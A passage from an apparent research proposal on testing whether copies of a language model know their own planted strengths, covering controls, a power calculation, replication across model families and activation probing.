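6. A positive control, such as a copy that has also learned its own scores in the test domains during training. Its reports have to succeed in the same test.
7. Reports by the other copies about the copy under test, to check that a positive result would really reflect self-knowledge.

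The researchers would also have to decide in advance how strong a correlation would matter. A threshold of 0.3 is reasonable because it is close to the average correlation between people's ratings of their own abilities and their performance. Suppose the planted strengths have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each domain has 100 questions, with accuracy around 0.8. The measured accuracies would then have a reliability of 0.86, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.28. Six copies with 20 domains each would give slightly more than 80 percent power to detect it, if their errors are independent. If the true correlation were zero, the study would have about the same chance of producing a 95 percent confidence interval entirely below 0.28. The study would require 12,000 test answers, plus the reports and bets.

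Testing six copies of one model would still provide evidence about only that model. *Beyond the null*, which draws on animal experiments, lists both small and unrepresentative samples among the common reasons for false negatives. The researchers should therefore repeat the study with at least one other model family and include a large, recent model.

If neither the model's reports nor its bets followed the planted strengths, researchers could use a probe to test whether its activations contain any information about them. If the probe succeeded, that would suggest the model has information it can't use when reporting or betting. If the probe also failed, the researchers would have no evidence that the model has an estimate of its strengths.
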